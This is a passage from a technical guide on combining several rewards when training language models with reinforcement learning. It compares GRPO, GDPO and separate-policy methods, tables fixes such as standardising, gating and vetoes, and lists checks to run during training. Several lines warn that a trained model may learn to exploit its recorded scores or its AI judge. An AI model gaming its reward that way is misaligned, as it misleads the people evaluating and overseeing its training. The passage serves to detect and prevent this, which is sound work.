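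$$z = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, z_k^{+} - \gamma\, z^{-}$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ is the score from the policy for reward $k$, $z^{-}$ is the score from the negative policy, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are their weights. Each reward policy learns from its own standardised reward, so a reward with a large spread can't dominate the others. The designer can also change the weights without retraining.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and GDPO on science questions. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers correct on both.

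| Model | GRPO | GDPO | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The reported average of 71.3 appears to be a calculation error. Its published components average 65.9, and using that figure reduces the lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6. The large gain for DeepSeek-R1 came mostly from better formatting. On the harder of the two question sets, the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 26% with GDPO to 81%, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

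Memory and computation grow with the number of policies, so three rewards require four policies in training and in use. The code can run them in parallel to limit the delay. The extra memory and computation are easiest to justify when users need different balances, such as more caution in one product than in another. A gate needs much less of both to enforce a fixed rule that correctness comes before brevity.

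### Choose a fix

The right fix depends on what is wrong with the reward.

| Situation | Choice | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficients state a deliberate exchange rate, such as half a point per 1,000 tokens | Keep the raw units | What happens in groups where only the penalty varies |
| The scales are arbitrary and the scores are reliable | Standardise each term, then apply the coefficients | Duplicate criteria, and groups with almost no spread |
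| A few extreme scores dominate, or only the order of the scores is trustworthy | Rank, or clip if the distances matter | The number of ties |
| Labelled outcomes exist for the quality that the judge rates | Calibrate | Whether the map holds within groups |
| One goal must come first | Gate the other rewards on it | The verifier's error rate and the share of groups with no pass |
| A response must never have a certain property | Veto | False alarms, and the lowest total without a veto |
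| Judge ratings are mostly noise or don't predict the outcome | Repair the judge or drop it | Signal and noise variance from repeated ratings |

It is best to start with the last row, because standardising or ranking noisy ratings enlarges the noise, then choose the units, and finally add gates or vetoes. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives some support to the second row. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two rewards of unequal variance, accuracy stayed at its peak when the researchers standardised each reward separately, but peaked early and then declined when they added the rewards before standardising.

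A designer can combine these fixes. In the worked example, half of the judge's variance was noise, so the first step would be to average several ratings or use the judge's probabilities. Since the verifier already checks correctness, the judge should rate something else, such as clarity. If brevity matters less than correctness, the length term can become a brevity bonus for correct answers, capped below the reward for correctness.

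### Checks during training

The balance changes as the model learns, so the training code should keep recording it. The following checks need only each response's separate scores, total score and advantage.

- The spread of each term within groups, and the share of groups in which the term is constant. Separate figures for each task prevent an average from hiding a problem in one of them.
- The effective weight of each term, calculated separately for groups with mixed outcomes, all passes and all failures.
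- The change in advantages when one term is left out. A few hundred groups at regular intervals are enough.
- The number of correct responses with negative advantages, and of wrong responses with positive ones.
- The correlation between the advantages and the main reward. In the worked example, gating raises it from 0.64 to 0.92.

Leng and colleagues tracked a similar measure, the cosine between the advantages and the standardised main scores. On writing, the cosine was at most 0.76 with GDPO near the end of training, compared with at least 0.92 with their method.

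*LightningRL* (2026) reports the share of response pairs in a group that have nearly equal advantages. A high share can show that the reward fails to distinguish responses, but a low share isn't always better. In the worked example, gating raises the number of tied pairs from 3 to 15 out of 28 because, by design, it gives all six wrong answers the same reward.

Each goal also needs a measure that is not part of the reward, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the scores the code records. For correctness, this can be accuracy on new problems, graded by a separate answer checker. For length, it can be the length of the longest responses and the share of responses over the limit. For qualities that a judge rates, it can be ratings from human readers or from a second judge in another model family.

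Leng and colleagues' results show why the second judge is useful. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the judge used in training rated both versions of their method higher on writing than six of the seven methods they compared it with, but a second judge rated both lower than five of the seven.

### Warning signs and remedies

Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed two of the clearest warning signs. The model learned the length limit within about 100 steps while correctness fell. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving. With GRPO, it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps, when the longest responses also started to grow.

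| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The length reward is soon full while correctness falls | The model is learning the easier goal at the expense of the harder one | Gate the length reward or introduce it later |
| The average length reward stays full but the longest responses grow | A few violations disappear in the average | Track violations by group and keep the penalty active |
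| The total rises while accuracy on new problems falls | A secondary reward has taken over | Return to an earlier checkpoint and gate that reward |
| The verifier is constant in most groups | The prompts are too hard or too easy | Change the prompts, enlarge the groups or filter on verifier outcomes |
| Many correct responses have negative advantages | The penalty or the judge outweighs correctness | Limit the penalty or gate the secondary rewards |
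| The judge has a large effective weight but a tiny raw spread | Standardising has enlarged small or random differences | Put a floor under the divisor and average repeated ratings |
| Judge ratings rise but the outside measure does not | The model has learned to exploit the judge | Repair the judge, refit its calibration or veto the exploit |
| An adaptive coefficient stays at its maximum | The target is out of reach or the reward is too noisy | Lower the target and inspect the reward |

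A run can recover from an early fall in correctness, as GDPO's did. The designer can set a limit in advance, such as stopping the run if accuracy on new problems is still below its starting value after 200 steps. Gating can make the fall smaller. When Liu and colleagues gated the length reward for their 7-billion-parameter model, correctness dropped only slightly at the start and then gradually recovered.
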